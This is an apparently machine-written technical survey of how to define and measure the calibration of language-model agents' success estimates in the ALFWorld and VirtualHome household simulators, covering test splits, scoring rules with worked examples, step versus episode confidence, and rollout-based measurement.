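# Calibration of language-model agents' success estimates in ALFWorld and VirtualHome

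## ALFWorld, VirtualHome and what it means for an estimate to be calibrated

A language-model agent is a language model that reads observations from an environment and chooses actions until its task ends. Such agents are often tested on household chores in a simulated home. The agent gets a goal, such as putting a hot potato on the countertop, and has to find the potato, heat it and carry it over. Each complete attempt is an episode, which ends in success or failure. At any point in an episode, the agent can also give a success estimate, a number between 0 and 1 for its chance of finishing the task. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds. For example, when it gives 0.7, it should succeed about 70% of the time.

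An operator wants an agent's success estimate to decide whether to let the agent continue, have it check something first, or hand the task to a person. Hathidara (2026) gives this reason in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a study of agents in ALFWorld. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argued similarly in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that in medical diagnosis, a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low.

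ALFWorld and VirtualHome both simulate furnished homes. In the set-ups relevant here, each episode ends in success or failure, but the two simulators differ in how success is checked and in what the labels "seen" and "unseen" mean for their test sets. Nearly all the direct evidence on agents' success estimates comes from ALFWorld.

### A task in ALFWorld

ALFWorld builds on a visual benchmark called ALFRED. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) puts an agent in 3D rooms where it sees camera images and acts in small physical steps, such as turning left or picking up an object it has outlined in the image. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) adds a matching text game for the scenes, so an agent can do the same kind of chore by reading and typing. Language-model agents usually play the text version.

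Suppose the task is to heat a potato and put it on a countertop. The agent first reads the goal and a list of the furniture in the room. An example in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) begins "You are in the middle of a room" and lists numbered furniture, including an armchair and a coffee table. The list doesn't include what the furniture holds, so the agent has to look. In a good run, it goes to fridge 1, reads that the fridge is closed, opens it and reads that there is a potato inside. It then takes the potato, goes to microwave 1, heats the potato, goes to countertop 1 and puts the potato down. This takes seven actions if the agent guesses the potato's location correctly the first time, but could take thirty if it has a dozen cupboards to search.

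The original game has eleven kinds of action: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean, examine, and a check of what the agent is carrying. Some combine several physical movements. For example, "heat" includes operating the microwave's door and switch. If an action fails, the game replies "Nothing happens" and gives no reason, so an agent can't tell from the reply whether it misspelt an object or attempted something impossible. This may limit how much it can know about its chances of success. Set-ups differ in how much help they give. Hathidara's agent receives a list of the currently valid actions at every turn and only has to copy one of them.

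The game stores the state of the home as a set of facts (the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed) written in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. It checks success by comparing these facts with the task's goal conditions, which are written the same way. For the potato task, Shridhar and colleagues list three conditions: something is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. An agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop has met one of the three. Some studies report that fraction as partial credit, but an episode counts as a success only when every condition holds. A success estimate refers to this all-or-nothing outcome, which wasted trips don't affect except by using up time.

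Time does matter, because an episode also ends when the agent runs out of steps. In ALFRED, according to *OPEx* (2024), an agent succeeds when it meets the goal conditions and fails when it reaches the maximum number of steps. The original ALFWorld limit was 50, and *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses 50. Hathidara allows 30. The same agent in the same kitchen, finding its potato on the 35th action, would therefore succeed with a limit of 50 and fail with a limit of 30. Hathidara asks for the chance that the episode will succeed, but the prompt does not mention the limit.

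An agent's history is everything it has read and done so far in an episode. The simulator state is the full condition of the home, including things the agent hasn't seen, such as a potato in an unopened cupboard. An example in *STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on how an agent uses its history. The task is to find two pans and put them on the countertop. Three agents make the same first three moves: they look at cabinet 1, which has no pan, look at cabinet 2, which has one, and walk on to cabinet 3 without taking it. Two of them keep searching and fail. The third goes back for the pan and finishes after ten actions in all. The comparison is not quite fair, since cabinet 3 holds a second pan in the successful run and a plate in the two failed ones, but the first pan was in all three histories and only one agent used it.

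The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) makes this point about ALFWorld. Each episode shows only success or failure, so measuring the agent's probability of success takes repeated runs.

### The ALFWorld test sets

ALFWorld has six types of task, and Shridhar and colleagues divide the games into a training set and two test sets.

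| Task type | What the agent must do | Training | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it somewhere | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Hold an object and switch on a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object, then put it somewhere | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heat an object, then put it somewhere | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Cool an object, then put it somewhere | 533 | 25 | 21 |
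| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of one kind in one place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The seen test set consists of new games whose combination of task type, object, destination and room also occurs in training. The objects differ from those in training in location, number and appearance. In the ALFWorld paper's example, training had three red pencils in a drawer and the seen game has two blue pencils on a shelf. The text game leaves out colour, so the agent reads only "pencil 1" and "pencil 2", and only location and number differ. Unseen games always take place in rooms that are absent from training, with different furniture and layouts. The pairing of object and destination may still be familiar, since an agent may have put many potatoes on countertops in training before it encounters a new kitchen.

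Shridhar and colleagues meant the seen set to measure generalization within the training distribution and the unseen set to measure generalization outside it. This distinction applies to an agent trained on the 3,553 games. For a model that is prompted without any ALFWorld training, both sets are about equally new, apart from whatever its pretraining text contained, so the labels only separate two collections of rooms.

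Two things complicate comparisons between the seen and unseen games. First, the mix of tasks differs: plain Pick & Place makes up 25% of the seen games and 18% of the unseen ones, while Heat & Place goes from 11% to 17%. A difference in results may therefore come partly from the tasks rather than the rooms. Second, the unseen games probably include very few new rooms. ALFRED has 120 scenes, 108 of them in training, and Shridhar and colleagues report only four in its unseen validation set. ALFWorld's test sets are also validation sets, and if they follow the same division, the 134 unseen games share so few rooms that one difficult kitchen could account for a large share of the failures.

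Researchers still use both sets in full. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECOS*, tested on all 274 games, and their larger agent succeeded on 93.3% of seen tasks, averaged over the six types. Such a high success rate makes success estimates harder to study, because each pass through the seen set produces only about nine failures to predict.

### A task in VirtualHome

Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) began *VirtualHome* by asking crowd workers to describe ordinary activities at home and then translate the descriptions into programs, using an interface adapted from Scratch, a language for teaching children to code. A program is a list of steps, each made of an action and the objects it applies to. The program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit down and watch. Workers had to include steps that people leave unsaid, such as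 sitting down, because a robot would not add them itself.

The resulting 2,821 programs averaged 11.6 steps and covered 75 actions and 308 kinds of object. Puig and colleagues then built a simulator in the Unity game engine with six furnished homes of about 357 objects each, and animated the twelve most frequent actions so that a character could act out the programs. Workers who rated a sample of 100 programs found 64% complete, 28% missing a minor step and 8% missing a crucial one.

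The original VirtualHome work did not test whether an agent could find its way around a home. The character in the simulator has access to all the information about the home, and the software adds any missing objects that a program calls for before the program starts. Shridhar and colleagues named this full access to information as a difference from ALFRED, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. A VirtualHome program also lists what to do without stating what should be true at the end, so anyone who asks an agent for its chance of success must first define success.

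Wang and colleagues ran programs known to complete household tasks and recorded the final state of the home as the target for each task. Their agent reads a task's name and a short description (the sample in their prompt is "Drink", with the description "Drink water"). It then writes a thought and an action, reads the reply, and repeats this for up to 20 turns. The episode is a success if the final state of the home matches the target. For watching television, the target would presumably have the set switched on and the character on the sofa.

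ALFWorld's goal conditions cover only the few facts that matter to the task, whereas VirtualHome's target state records the result of one particular way of doing the chore. An agent that watches television from an armchair may therefore fail if the target state has it on the sofa. How often this happens depends on how much of the state has to match, and Wang and colleagues say only that it must match a predefined state. If an agent estimates a 0.9 chance of success, does the chore sensibly and fails the match, its estimate looks overconfident, though the fault is arguably in the check.

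Wang and colleagues also filtered their VirtualHome data, which originally contained 292 tasks and 1,374 distinct plans across 6,201 environments. They kept only plans of 3 to 10 steps in which every action could be executed and the run succeeded, which left 4,920 training cases and 494 test cases. (They also report an average of 11.5 turns, which is hard to reconcile with the 10-step limit.) Every task in the set therefore has a short plan that is known to solve it.

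Like ALFWorld, the VirtualHome set has a seen and an unseen part, but the rule for dividing them is looser. In the table that compares methods in both environments, Wang and colleagues define seen as held-out cases of tasks that occur in training, and unseen as new variations of tasks. These definitions don't mention new homes. If an agent's estimates get worse from seen to unseen in VirtualHome, the cause could therefore be new chores in a familiar home, whereas the unseen part of ALFWorld has new rooms.

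### Calibration and discrimination

Write *q* for the agent's estimate and *Y* for the outcome, 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimates are perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid q = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that the agent gives.}$$

Guo and colleagues give the example that, of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 are expected to be right. Their definition concerns a classifier's confidence in the label it has chosen. Here the estimate is always the probability of success, so low values are as meaningful as high ones, and an agent that gives 0.1 should succeed one time in ten. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) states the condition for any number of possible outcomes, which reduces to the condition above when there are only two.

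Calibration is a property of groups of estimates. If an agent estimates a 0.3 chance of heating a potato and then succeeds, that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, since three in ten such episodes should succeed. We can find a fault only by looking at a group of episodes with estimates at or near 0.3.

An agent's estimates can be perfectly calibrated without showing which episodes are more likely to succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 episodes, so that its base rate (the overall share of successes) is 0.2, and it gives an estimate of 0.2 for every episode. The estimates are perfectly calibrated because a fifth of the episodes given 0.2 succeed. However, they do not help an operator who has time to supervise only ten episodes decide which ten to choose. That requires discrimination, meaning estimates that tend to be higher for episodes that succeed than for episodes that fail.

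An agent's estimates can also rank its attempts perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. An agent might give 0.9 before every success and 0.8 before every failure. Anyone who knew this could set a threshold of 0.85 and catch every failure, but an operator who took the numbers at face value and stepped in only below 0.5 would never step in.

Several papers on household agents have "calibration" in the title but use the word in a different sense. In *STeCa*, it means correcting an agent's course after a bad action, which concerns the agent's behavior rather than any probability it gives.

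### Three scores and a worked example

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between estimates and success rates. One sorts the *n* cases into bins by their estimate. Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width. For each bin *B* one takes the distance between the average estimate and the share of successes, and then averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of cases in it:

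$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean estimate}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. With *S* successes and *F* failures,

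$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{S \cdot F} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{successes}} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{failures}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[q_i > q_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[q_i = q_j] \Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means that every success received a higher estimate than every failure, and estimates unrelated to the outcome give a value of 0.5.

An agent might estimate its chance of success in ten cases. In five it estimates 0.8 and succeeds in three. In the other five it estimates 0.4 and succeeds in two.

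The cases estimated at 0.8 have a success rate of 0.6, a gap of 0.2. The cases estimated at 0.4 have a success rate of 0.4, so they have no gap. Each group is half of the total, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

For the Brier score, a success estimated at 0.8 adds 0.2² = 0.04 and a failure adds 0.8² = 0.64. At 0.4, a success adds 0.36 and a failure adds 0.16. The total is 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 2.60, and the score is the mean over the ten cases, 0.26.

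AUROC compares each of the five successes with each of the five failures, which makes 25 pairs. In 9 pairs the success has the higher estimate, 0.8 against 0.4, and in 4 the failure does. The other 12 pairs are ties and count as half each. AUROC is therefore (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

The table sets this agent beside three others that face ten cases with five successes.

| Estimates | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
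|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 and 0.4, as above | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, for the same two groups | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 before each success, 0.8 before each failure | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

The constant 0.5 beats the first agent on both ECE and the Brier score, although only the first agent's estimates contain information about which cases will fail. The agent's overconfidence at 0.8 raises its Brier score slightly more than this information lowers it. Replacing 0.8 with 0.6, the true rate for that group, leaves its ranking of the cases unchanged and reduces its Brier score to 0.24, just below the constant's.

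The Brier score behaves like this because it mixes the two properties. If a case has a true success probability *p* and the agent gives *q*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right comes from the randomness of the outcome, which no estimate can remove. The second is the agent's error, which is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the agent gets the best expected score only by giving its true probability of success. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Always estimating the base rate *b* gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when half the episodes succeed and 0.16 when a fifth do. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

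Hathidara's ALFWorld results show the same pattern as the first row of the table, but more strongly. Before any special training, an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 20.1% of its episodes. Its stated confidence over the first three steps averaged 0.477, with an ECE of 0.277, a Brier score of 0.229 and an AUROC of 0.689. A constant estimate of 0.201 would have had an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.161, but it could not have distinguished episodes likely to succeed from those likely to fail.

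## Deciding what the agent is asked to predict

Before anyone can score a success estimate, they have to settle which event it is about. Hathidara trains agents to predict the outcome of the whole episode from what they have seen so far. If $h_t$ is the history at step *t* and *Y* is again the outcome, the target is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

An agent that estimates its probability of success at every step of an episode makes a series of predictions about one event, whether it completes the task. That probability usually rises when the agent finds the object it needs and falls when a search turns up nothing.

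The layout of the prompt affects what the confidence estimate means. Hathidara's agent writes its next action on one line and, on the line below, its confidence that "THIS EPISODE will ultimately succeed", as a whole number from 0 to 100, so it has already chosen an action when it gives the estimate. If that action is to walk away from a pan it needs, the estimate should be lower. Strictly, the history should include the chosen action, and anyone who reruns the episode to check the estimate should start with that action instead of letting the agent choose again.

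### What the target depends on

$P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$ is undefined until we specify everything that affects the rest of the episode, including which model is acting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports ALFWorld runs in which two small open models played the same 134 unseen games with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51.4% of its episodes and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 31.7%.

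The agent's chance of success also depends on its prompt and tools. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave agents a tool that lists the places where an object might be and a checker that rejects impossible actions. Every model they tested did better with both than without them. They also stopped an episode after ten invalid actions in a row, which changes the chance of success for an agent that tends to get stuck.

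Decoding temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. ALFWorld's text game gives the same reply to the same action, so an agent restarted from the same point at temperature 0 would repeat itself, apart from small numerical differences between runs, and its success rate would be 0 or 1. Rates between 0 and 1 require some randomness. Lin and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, and Hathidara at 1.0.

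An example shows the effect of the step limit. One kitchen in Kumar and colleagues' prompts has 25 places to look, including six cabinets, and the task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. Suppose the mug is in cabinet 4, and the agent has used 18 actions to check everything except the cabinets, which are all closed. It now tries the cabinets in random order, without repeats. Each takes two actions, one to walk there and one to open the door. Once the agent finds the mug, it needs five more actions: take the mug, walk to the sink, clean the mug, walk to the coffee machine and put the mug in.

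With a limit of 50, the agent has 32 actions left. The slowest search takes 12 + 5 = 17 actions, so it always succeeds. With a limit of 30, it has 12 actions left and can open three cabinets and still finish. The mug is among the first three half the time, so the success rate is 0.5. With a limit of 25, it can open only one, and the rate is 1/6.

The agent may have read exactly the same text in both cases. If the prompt leaves out the step limit, as Hathidara's does, the agent cannot then give 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one. Adding the limit and the number of steps used so far to the prompt would fix this.

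### Other probabilities that go by the name of confidence

Researchers also use "confidence" for other probabilities. The table gives the right answers to four questions about the agent in the mug kitchen when it has 12 actions left and six cabinets to search.

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Will this episode end in success? | 0.5 |
| Is the mug in the next cabinet the agent opens? | 1/6 |
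| Will opening the next cabinet be productive? | 1/6 if only finding the mug counts, 1 if ruling out a cabinet counts |
| Was the finished attempt correct? | 0 or 1, once the episode is over |

In *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), before each action, a language model acting as a critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task. After the episode, a model reviews the whole run and labels each action productive or unproductive by majority over five votes. The method stores these labels with the critic's original estimates. For each later action, it gives the critic up to four similar stored cases, two productive and two unproductive. On Mind2Web, a collection of recorded web tasks, the stored cases reduced the ECE of a GPT-5.4 critic from 0.318 to 0.176.

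An estimate for each action helps an operator who has to approve or block actions one at a time. The chance that the whole episode succeeds is probably the wrong number for that decision. As Zeng and colleagues point out, an agent may delete a file long before anyone can see that the task has failed. However, few actions in ALFWorld do lasting damage, and Zeng and colleagues tested web, phone and command-line tasks, not household chores.

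Their results also depend heavily on the definition of "productive". A rule that required each Mind2Web action to match a human annotator's choice counted 19.4% of actions as productive, while a language-model judge that also accepted harmless exploration and alternative routes counted 31.7%. The same critic's scores had an ECE of 0.176 under the rule's labels and 0.076 under the judge's. An ALFWorld evaluator would likewise have to decide whether opening an empty cabinet counts as productive. Hathidara's reason for predicting the outcome of the episode is that many routes lead to the goal, so there is often no single correct next action, whereas the game checks the goal itself.

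In *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one model keeps a list of claims about the environment, such as where an object is, and gives each claim one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from this list and the latest observation, without reading the full history. The labels approximate $P(s_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of the environment state $s_t$ given the history $h_t$. During an episode, the Brier score of these beliefs fell from 0.40 to 0.28, and the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52%. Most of the tests used TextWorld, a generator of text adventures, but the method also had a success rate on ALFWorld 2.85 percentage points higher than the best of the trained alternatives.

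Good beliefs help an agent, but they aren't the same as a success estimate. In the mug kitchen with a limit of 50, the agent has a one-in-six chance of guessing where the mug is, yet it is certain to finish. An agent can know where an object is and still fail, like the two agents in the earlier pan example.

Asking for an agent's confidence after it finishes an attempt is closest to the usual practice in question answering, where a model gives an answer and then the chance that it is right. Lin and colleagues describe a method for agents, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, that computes a confidence from features of the whole run. In ALFWorld, the length of a finished episode is nearly enough to tell whether it succeeded, because successful episodes stop early and failed ones run to the limit. Lin and colleagues fitted a simple forecast that used only the current step number, and it had a Brier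 score of 0.168 on the Qwen runs. Adding each episode's final length, which no operator knows while the agent is still working, reduced the score by about 0.165, almost to zero. Asking for confidence after the attempt makes more sense in VirtualHome, where an agent can finish a chore without knowing whether the result matches the target state.

### What the agent has read and what is in the house

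Checking an estimate against repeated runs requires starting them from the same state, which can mean the same simulator state or the same agent history. Runs with the same history can still differ in simulator state. In an example from Kumar and colleagues' prompt, the agent reads "The fridge 1 is closed", opens it, and only then sees that it holds a cup, an egg and two potatoes. Until then, its history would have been the same whatever the fridge contained.

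Two agents in the same simulator state can have different success rates because their histories differ. Suppose one agent in the mug kitchen has looked in cabinets 1 to 3 and closed them again, while another has spent as many actions walking between countertops. Both now stand at the sink with 12 actions left, all six cabinets closed and the mug in cabinet 4. The first agent has three cabinets left to search and enough actions to open all three, so it always succeeds. The second can also open three, but has six left to search, so it succeeds half the time. Researchers who restart an agent therefore have to restore its history as well as the simulator state.

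A good estimate can look bad in the opposite case, where one history fits several possible simulator states. Suppose now that the agent always searches the cabinets in order, from 1 to 6, and has 12 actions left, enough for the first three. According to Kumar and colleagues, ALFWorld is equally likely to place an object in any of the receptacles it allows for that object. If it allows all six cabinets for the mug, and the agent has ruled out everything else, each cabinet has a 1/6 chance of holding the mug. The agent will find the mug in time in half of all such games, so its estimate of 0.5 is exactly right given its history.

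If we restart the agent a hundred times in one of these games, it fails every time when the mug is in cabinet 4 and succeeds every time when the mug is in cabinet 2. The estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in either case, although the agent could not have made a better estimate without opening a cabinet.

If $r(s, h)$ is the success rate when the history is *h* and the simulator state is *s*, the target is the average of these rates over the states that the history leaves open:

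$$P(Y = 1 \mid h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\, r(s, h)$$

The expected squared gap between an estimate *q* and the rate measured in a single game then splits into two parts:

$$E\bigl[(q - r(s,h))^2 \mid h\bigr] = \bigl(q - P(Y=1 \mid h)\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\bigl(r(s,h) \mid h\bigr)$$

The first part is the agent's error, and the second comes from what the agent has had no chance to see. In the cabinet example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25.

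A fair test compares the agent's estimate with the success rate among games that share the same history. Two games rarely produce identical histories, so an evaluator instead gathers many games in which the agent estimated about 0.5 and checks whether about half the runs succeed. Differences such as whether the mug is in cabinet 2 or cabinet 4 then average out, but only if the evaluator uses many different games rather than repeating a few. Lin and colleagues' 512 Qwen episodes contain only 134 starting arrangements of objects, because each game was played about four times.

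The target also depends on how the games hide objects. Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that a few of the permitted places were much more likely than the rest to hold the object, following a Zipf distribution with exponent 1.25. The rooms and tasks stayed the same, but agents without the location tool did worse. With six cabinets, that distribution puts 80% of the probability on the three most likely ones. Given the same history, the agent's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if those are the three it opens first, and falls to 0.2 if they are the three it never reaches.

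An agent judged by its history isn't penalized for not knowing where a particular object is, but it is penalized for a wrong idea of where such objects usually are. In one of Kumar and colleagues' games, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg, and it used all 30 actions searching the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners. The egg was in the garbage can, which is an odd place for an egg in a real kitchen but an ordinary one in ALFWorld. Eggs are also never placed in some of the locations the agent checked. An agent that estimated its chances from real kitchens would tend to be overconfident in such games, and its score should reflect that error.

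### Confidence in each step and in the whole episode

An episode consists of steps, so it is tempting to ask for a confidence in each step and multiply. Lin and colleagues show why this can fail, starting from two definitions. Let $c_t$ be the agent's confidence in step *t*, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if that step achieves its own local goal. The agent has step-level calibration if

$$P(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

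Trajectory-level calibration concerns the estimate $\hat{R}(h_t)$ that the whole episode will succeed. It requires that

$$P\bigl(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r\bigr) = r \quad \text{for every } r, \text{ at each step } t \text{ separately}$$

where the probability covers only the episodes that last until step *t*. The second definition is the calibration of success estimates, with the added demand that it hold at every step.

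That requirement is strict because the episodes still running at step 20 are a different group from those that began. In the Qwen runs, 67.8% of episodes reached step 20, and 51.4% of all episodes succeeded. If the other 32.2% ended early because they succeeded, the remaining 19.2 percentage points of success came from episodes still running at step 20, so about 28% of those succeeded. An agent that estimated 0.51 at every step would be calibrated at the start and far too confident by step 20. Pooling all the steps could hide such overconfidence if an agent's early estimates were too low.

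Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that multiplying calibrated confidences in each step can give the wrong probability of completing a task. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the agent completes the task half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, a confidence of 1/2 in each is still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the agent never completes the task.

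The step confidences leave out how the steps depend on each other. If two steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1 \sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of step *i*'s outcome, the square root of $p_i(1-p_i)$. With both probabilities at 1/2, both standard deviations are 1/2 as well and the chance is 1/4 + $\rho$/4, which gives 1/2 when $\rho$ = 1 and 0 when $\rho$ = −1.

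In a household task, one would expect errors at different steps to be positively correlated. An agent that misreads "mug" as "cup" will look for the wrong object and then put it in the coffee machine. Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld by counting a step as an error if it lengthened the plan that the game's built-in expert would need to finish. Qwen's chance of getting through 20 steps without an error was 0.622, higher than the 0.490 given by multiplying the success rates of the separate steps, because its errors were concentrated in some episodes.

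Another difficulty is that an agent's stated confidence can be too low for its individual steps and too high for the whole episode. Over the last ten steps before the limit, Qwen's confidence in its steps was 0.31 below the share that were correct, while its estimate for the episode was 0.42 above the success rate.

Multiplying also assumes that one failed step ruins the episode, because $Y = Y_1 \times Y_2 \times \dots \times Y_T$ is 0 whenever any $Y_t$ is 0. Lin and colleagues state that agents that retry or re-plan don't satisfy this assumption. It often fails in household tasks, as when the agent walked past a pan, then went back for it and finished the task. It also fails in the other direction, because an agent can open one sensible cabinet after another, make no mistakes and still run out of steps.

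Lin and colleagues consider a definition that would make the product valid. A step counts as successful if the task can still be completed afterwards, so an episode succeeds exactly when every step does. But this label is hard to observe during a run, and in ALFWorld it would carry little information about the agent. In the mug kitchen, a perfect player needs seven actions to fetch the mug from cabinet 4 and finish, so every step would count as a success until fewer than seven remained, even if the agent were walking in circles. Trajectory-level calibration needs neither the assumption nor the label, because it compares each estimate with the episode's outcome.

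An agent can repair a mistake and still fail the task. Among ALFWorld episodes with at least one error, the expert's remaining plan returned to its earlier length in 60% of Qwen's episodes and 63% of Llama's, but only 10% and 8% of these episodes ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps that the agents spent undoing the damage. This is plausible, but any ALFWorld episode that never reaches its goal runs to the step limit, so running out of steps doesn't identify the cause. Restarting the agents from just after each repair with a longer limit would show how many had only needed more steps.

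## Measuring how often the agent succeeds from the same state

Suppose an agent is 18 steps into a task and estimates a 0.6 chance of finishing it. To check this estimate, an evaluator can return the agent to that state many times and let it continue to the end of the episode. Each continuation is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed is the success rate from that state. Researchers have used each part of this procedure in ALFWorld, though usually to train agents rather than to check their predictions.

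### Returning to a state

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Run the agent once, and record every action, observation and prompt.
2. Choose a step *t* without looking at how the run ended.
3. Reset the simulator to the same game and replay the recorded actions up to step *t*. This needs no calls to the language model.
4. Compare each observation with the recorded one, and discard the replay if any differs.
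5. Rebuild the prompt exactly as the agent saw it at step *t*.
6. Let the agent continue to the end of the episode. If it gave its estimate after choosing an action, start with that action.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there are *N* rollouts, and count the successes, *k*. The measured success rate is *k*/*N*.

Replay works only if the simulator responds the same way each time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), on Atari games, calls an environment reproducible if it always starts in the same configuration and always gives the same observation after the same actions. ALFWorld appears to behave this way once the game is fixed. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, wanted to show a model what each possible command would do before it chose one. ALFWorld keeps its state inside a C library, so a Python program can't copy it directly.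 Instead, they duplicated the whole running process once per command and read each duplicate's reply. The replies matched the real game's at every step.

An evaluator could use the same trick to skip the replay by duplicating the process at step *t* once per rollout. This would save little time, since replaying 20 text commands is quick compared with making 20 calls to a language model.

Restoring a state takes more care in other simulators. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) restores simulated robots to a point mid-run by saving the physics state, the agent's stored observations and the random seed, which determines where objects and targets go. In VirtualHome, an evaluator should save the home's state after the software has added any missing objects.

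The check in step 4 can miss a difference inside an unopened cupboard. Comparing the game's stored facts as well as its text would catch this.

Step 5 matters as much as the replay. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let an agent return to an earlier point in ALFWorld and other environments when it gets stuck. They restore both the environment state and the agent's history from a checkpoint, but keep a separate memory of lessons from the abandoned attempt. This memory helps an agent finish its task, but it would ruin a measurement, because by the tenth rollout it would already contain the places where the agent found the mug in the first nine.

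The amount of history to restore depends on the agent. The agent in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* sees only its last two exchanges with the game and the number of steps it has taken, so resetting that number to zero would change the prompt. The replayed actions should also count toward the step limit. An agent restored at step 18 of 50 has 32 actions left, and giving it 50 more would raise its success rate.

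### Temperature and the choice of states

The rollouts should use the same temperature as the agent whose estimate is being tested. Rollouts at temperature 0 will be nearly identical, so fifty of them give little more information than one, and 50 successes out of 50 would be much weaker evidence of a high success rate than they appear to be.

Rollouts from the same state may differ even without deliberate randomness. Yang and colleagues used Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option it is offered. When they repeated an identical request, Jev's top choice changed 12% of the time. In two full passes through the 134 unseen ALFWorld games, it solved 42 and then 39. An evaluator can't control how much of this accidental variation there is, so it is better to set a temperature above 0 and use a different random seed for each rollout.

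Training research often uses different temperatures for training and testing. The agent in the continuation-sharing paper trains at temperature 1.0 and is tested at 0.4. A success rate from its training rollouts would therefore reflect more random behavior than the tested agent's.

The choice of states can also bias the result. Failed ALFWorld episodes run to the step limit, so they contribute more steps than successful ones. If one episode succeeds in 10 steps and another fails after 50, five-sixths of the recorded steps come from the failure, and a random sample of steps would make the agent look much worse than its 50% success rate. Sampling states at fixed steps, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20, and reporting each separately avoids this.

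The states should also come from the agent's own runs. Yang and colleagues tested single decisions along the runs of ALFWorld's built-in expert and kept only the 122 of 134 unseen games that the expert solved. That suits their question of whether Jev picks a sensible next command. But an agent's own runs include many situations that the expert never gets into, and an operator most needs a good estimate in those situations.

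### How many rollouts

A success rate measured from a few rollouts is very uncertain. The table shows exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% intervals for an agent that succeeds in 60% of its rollouts, and the standard error of the measured rate when the true rate is 0.6.

| Successes | Rollouts | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 3 | 5 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0.15 |
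| 12 | 20 | 0.36 to 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.45 to 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.05 |

Three successes in five runs barely help us judge whether an estimate of 0.6 was right, since the confidence interval also includes 0.2 and 0.9. Even five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 0.52.

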